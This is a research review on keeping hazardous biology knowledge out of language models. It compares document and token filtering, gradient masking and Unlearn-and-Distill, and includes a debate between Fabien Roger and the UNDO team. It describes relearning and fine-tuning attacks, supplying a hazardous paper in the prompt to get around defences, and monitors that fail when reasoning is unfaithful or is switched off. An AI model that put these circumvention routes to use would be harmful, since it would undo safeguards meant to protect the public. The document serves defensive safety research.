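A model trained without the unwanted material has no weights left over from learning it and no teacher model that could pass it on. Lee and colleagues treat such a model as the standard that distillation should reach. In their experiments, however, the unwanted text was easy to tell apart from the rest. Hazardous biology is harder to separate because it uses the same language as harmless biology, and a developer has to find it among hundreds of millions of documents.

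### Filtering hazardous biology from 550 billion tokens

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models on 550 billion tokens each. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as Lee and colleagues' language model. One was trained on unfiltered text, and the others on text filtered to remove hazardous biology.

The filter has two stages. The first flags any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms that a language model picked out of the biology papers in WMDP's forget corpus. In one test, this stage caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the flagged documents and releases those it rates as safe.

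The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of the main corpus and 9.4% of the higher-quality text used at the end of training. The weak filter treated the main corpus the same way but used the classifier on the higher-quality text, where it removed 5.0%. The version that needed the most compute ran both stages over all the text and added 0.83% to the training compute.

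| Accuracy | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

Random guessing would score 25% on each test. The first row leaves out 405 WMDP questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the second row, the model never sees the options together, and the option it gives the highest probability counts as its answer.

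The filtered models scored close to chance only when they could not compare the options. When they could, they scored 9 or 10 points above chance. Some clues may have remained after the 405 questions were removed, or ordinary biology may be enough to rule out some of the wrong answers. The unfiltered model was also weak on that test, scoring only 18 points above chance, which limited how much the filter could remove.

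The relearning attack trained the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, compared with 500 steps and 8 million tokens in Lee and colleagues' attack. The text was WMDP's biology corpus, which includes papers that experts used to write the test questions. The filtered models resisted relearning more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles activations on hazardous text. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

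O'Brien and colleagues report only one learning rate for this attack, while Lee and colleagues tried several and kept the best result, so a better-tuned attack might have succeeded sooner. The attack took 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, and needing that much compute would not stop a determined attacker. Good training data may be harder to obtain, since WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make.

The team has released both the filtered and the unfiltered models, which approximate the pair of reference model and oracle that studies of large models usually lack. A researcher could apply CIR to the unfiltered model, probably within minutes, and then run the same attack on the edited model and a filtered one. Testing Unlearn-and-Distill would take far more compute. Each original model took about 15,600 GPU-hours to train, so distilling a fresh student of the same size on the same amount of text would take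 about 20,000.

### Filtering words within a document

Removing whole documents discards harmless text and misses short hazardous passages in otherwise safe documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore labels individual tokens. The models in the study were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. In one version, the model reads a flagged token but gets no training signal for predicting it. Another version also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

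When both methods reduced performance on medical text equally, filtering tokens harmed performance on biology less than filtering documents. With token filtering, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

The 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation, because the largest model used only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest if the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size. The exam results are easier to interpret. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Rathi and Radford also report that filtering was ten times as robust to fine-tuning attacks as a leading unlearning method.

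### Steering the capability into weights that can be deleted

When a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as it would from any other. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a method designed to limit the damage from such mistakes. It reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted capability before training and sets those weights to zero afterwards.

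The method trains differently on each text depending on how a classifier labelled it and how confidently. On forget text, the whole network makes the prediction, but the training step changes only the reserved weights. On text confidently labelled as safe, the method switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to predict without them. On all other text, the method trains the whole network as usual.

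Unlabelled forget text could therefore change any weight. But once the reserved weights have learned from labelled examples, they supply much of the prediction. Suppose the correct score for a token is 6 and the reserved weights contribute 5. The remaining error is 1 instead of 6, so the other weights have less to learn. Shilov and colleagues found signs of this when they measured gradients without masking. Forget text updated the reserved weights much more strongly than other text did.

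The simplest test of SGTM used TinyStories in English and Spanish and aimed to remove Spanish. The model had 64 million parameters, and SGTM reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward units in each layer for Spanish. When the labels missed 1% of the Spanish stories, SGTM removed almost as much Spanish as a perfect filter, and clearly more than a filter with the same 1% error. But the SGTM model's English was slightly worse, about as good as the filtered model's was 80% of the way through training.

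Deletion still worked with much less accurate labels. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was not labeled as Spanish. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. This percentage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging but only weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

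The second test removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. The labels came from an existing Wikipedia classifier, so the labeling errors were realistic. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss, as a share of its full training run.

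| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 93% | 33% | 62% |
| General knowledge | 110% | 115% | 95% |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. It had a 5% compute penalty on general knowledge (6% elsewhere in the paper). The filters score above 100% on general knowledge because their models were trained on other articles in the time saved on biology.

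Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model on equal parts biology and other text until its biology loss matched the unfiltered model's. The model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million biology tokens, the weak-filter model needed 85 million, and the strict-filter and SGTM models needed 92 million each. The unfiltered model's original training included about 137 million biology tokens, so the SGTM model needed two-thirds of that amount and the RMU model about a tenth.

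SGTM's resistance may partly reflect its slightly poorer general knowledge. Compared with filtered models whose training was stopped early, at a similar level of general knowledge, SGTM regained biology knowledge faster at first than the weakly filtered model and then followed the same curve. Some of that knowledge was therefore easy to restore, though most was not. The comparison with unlearning methods also goes only as far as RMU, which is much easier to beat than CIR.

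The team expects filtering mistakes to matter more in larger models, which learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with scale. Both can be true because Rathi and Radford compare each filtered model with an unfiltered one. A large model may learn more medicine than a small one from the text a filter misses, yet still fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart.

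### Whether distilling an unlearned model is filtering by another name

Fabien Roger doubted that Unlearn-and-Distill differs much from filtering, at least when RMU was applied to the teacher. He suspects that RMU makes a model produce noise only on text that looks harmful. If so, the teacher has a built-in classifier, which determines which tokens the student learns nothing from during distillation.

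A developer could make the same decision explicitly by labeling a small sample of text, training a classifier on it and running the classifier over the corpus. For each harmful token, they would skip the training step or give the student noise to copy. For every other token, they would use the original model's probabilities. On this view, RMU's main advantage is that it saves compute by using one model to both classify and teach. Roger thought developers could save much of this compute in other ways, such as by adding a small classifying output to the teacher.

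The UNDO team replied that the teacher's outputs on harmless text matter too, because they can leak information stored in the teacher. Neither side had experiments showing whether an RMU teacher leaks less than the original model.

The small RMU teachers fit Roger's description poorly. In arithmetic, RMU badly damaged addition and subtraction, so it greatly changed the outputs on harmless problems. That doesn't prove the team right, because a teacher can get worse at addition while its outputs still contain the same information about multiplication. In Zephyr-7B, RMU barely lowered MMLU accuracy, so his description may be more accurate for larger models.

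A direct test would train two fresh students, one of which would copy an RMU teacher. The other would copy the original model, except on tokens where the RMU teacher produces noise, which it would copy instead. If both students relearned equally fast, Roger would be right about RMU. The result might not carry over to MaxEnt or GradDiff, which work differently and made better teachers in arithmetic.

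The team also argued that unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data in the language task, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it. Roger answered that a classifier can also be trained on a small labeled sample and then label the rest automatically.

*Deep Ignorance* supports him on this point. Its classifier learned from 198,184 labelled documents, equivalent to about 0.04% of the documents in the corpus. A language model, rather than an expert, supplied many of the labels. For biology, the expert labels came from the WMDP collection, which Lee and colleagues also used to build their forget and retain data. Both approaches can therefore require about the same human effort.

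Missing a document may do less harm in Unlearn-and-Distill than in data filtering. With filtering, the model trains directly on any document the filter misses. In Unlearn-and-Distill, the student sees only the teacher's response to that document, and the teacher may suppress material that was not in its forget set. This clearly happened with Korean, where a few hundred texts were enough to suppress the whole language. Nobody has tested whether it happens for a subject with less clear boundaries by deliberately leaving part of that subject out of the forget set.

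The team's last argument was that developers can refine the suppression before starting distillation. Developers can see the effects of a data filter only after training, and a harmful ability may come from combining pieces of knowledge that are harmless on their own. Unlearning, by contrast, starts from behaviour already observed, and the developer can repeat a poor first attempt within minutes.

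Roger objected that good behaviour is weak evidence here because current unlearning is shallow. A model may refuse to help with a bioweapon and still predict dangerous text well. To find out whether it can, the developer would have to check its outputs on such text, which is about as informative as checking a classifier on labelled examples.

He is probably right about material that somebody can label. But a classifier can't flag a dangerous combination of individually harmless documents, so the team's argument holds for abilities that arise from such combinations. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether such abilities emerge in practice from filtered data. Even if they do, a developer can evaluate the teacher with little compute but can't learn how well the student resists relearning until after distillation.

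Roger also suggested using unlearning losses during pretraining, so that the model trains against harmful text instead of skipping it. Another participant recalled that this had disrupted learning in general, but could not name a source. O'Brien and colleagues tried a related idea, training on biology papers that a language model had rewritten with false information. With these papers, their filtered models seemed to relearn slightly more slowly, but they often scored higher on hazardous biology before any attack. The slower relearning is weak evidence that training on bad answers adds some resistance. A noise-trained oracle would measure that effect properly.

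### When a developer has to decide

The approaches differ most in how early a developer has to know what to remove.

| | When the target must be known | Labels needed | Extra training | How to revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before pretraining | A small sample to train a classifier, which then labels the corpus | None; the filter itself added under 1% in *Deep Ignorance* | Train the model again |
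| Gradient masking | Before pretraining | As for filtering, but missed examples do less harm | About 5% more compute for the same general knowledge | Train the model again |
| Unlearn-and-Distill | Before distillation | Small forget and retain sets | Roughly a second pretraining run, unless the developer distills anyway | Unlearn and distill again |
| Weight-level unlearning | Before release | Small forget and retain sets | Minutes to hours | Edit the original model again |

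A developer who knows the hazard in advance and can define it well enough for a classifier to detect has little reason to choose Unlearn-and-Distill over filtering. Unlearn-and-Distill is more useful when someone discovers the hazard after the model is trained, especially if the developer was already planning to distill it.

Developers may also want a version that keeps the capability, for example for trusted medical researchers. Filtering would require a second training run, whereas Unlearn-and-Distill leaves the original model available. SGTM can provide both versions in one run, because the model is complete until developers delete its reserved weights. In the default settings, though, the complete model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. A looser setting raised this figure to 70%, but it also raised the figure after deletion from 1% to 12%.

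Some targets are a poor fit for all of these approaches. Attack and defence in computer security rely on much of the same knowledge, so any boundary between them will be partly arbitrary. Filtering also seems to work less well for tendencies than for knowledge. In earlier studies, models whose training data excluded toxic text were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a tendency needs no precise information, so it can emerge from many kinds of text, whereas specialised facts come from only a few documents.

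### Knowledge that comes back through the prompt or by reasoning

A model can use a fact it never learned if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. Their filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and provided the abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness.

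If a fresh student learned from its MaxEnt teacher to answer hazardous biology questions with noise, it might at first also be unable to use text on the subject in a prompt. That protection would resemble circuit breaking, and fine-tuning could probably remove it in the same way.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. Someone who can find the right paper and paste it into a prompt could also read it, so the model may add little. The model's ability to use information it is given can also be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, which could connect the model to a database of sensitive biology only for vetted users.

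A capable model might also work out what it was never taught. A model that can add can calculate 7 × 8 by adding seven eights, even if it has never seen a multiplication table. But reasoning cannot produce a stranger's birth year or the Korean word for "bridge" from English text alone. Hazardous biology lies between these cases, because some of it follows from general principles and some depends on experimental results. The filtered and masked models described here were too small to show how much a model that reasons well could recover.

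The UNDO team argued that removal would still help because the model would need longer and more explicit reasoning, which the developer could monitor. Monitoring works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing and the developer controls the deployment, since an attacker can turn off the monitor once the weights are public.

### What developers report

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading AI companies use some basic form of data filtering for safety. Outsiders can't easily judge how well it works. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that the developers who mentioned filtering harmful content didn't say precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. In 2026, model cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, still often omitted the amount of data filtered and the computing power used to filter it, according to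 *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

These accounts concern filtering, and they leave open whether any developer unlearns a teacher before distilling it.
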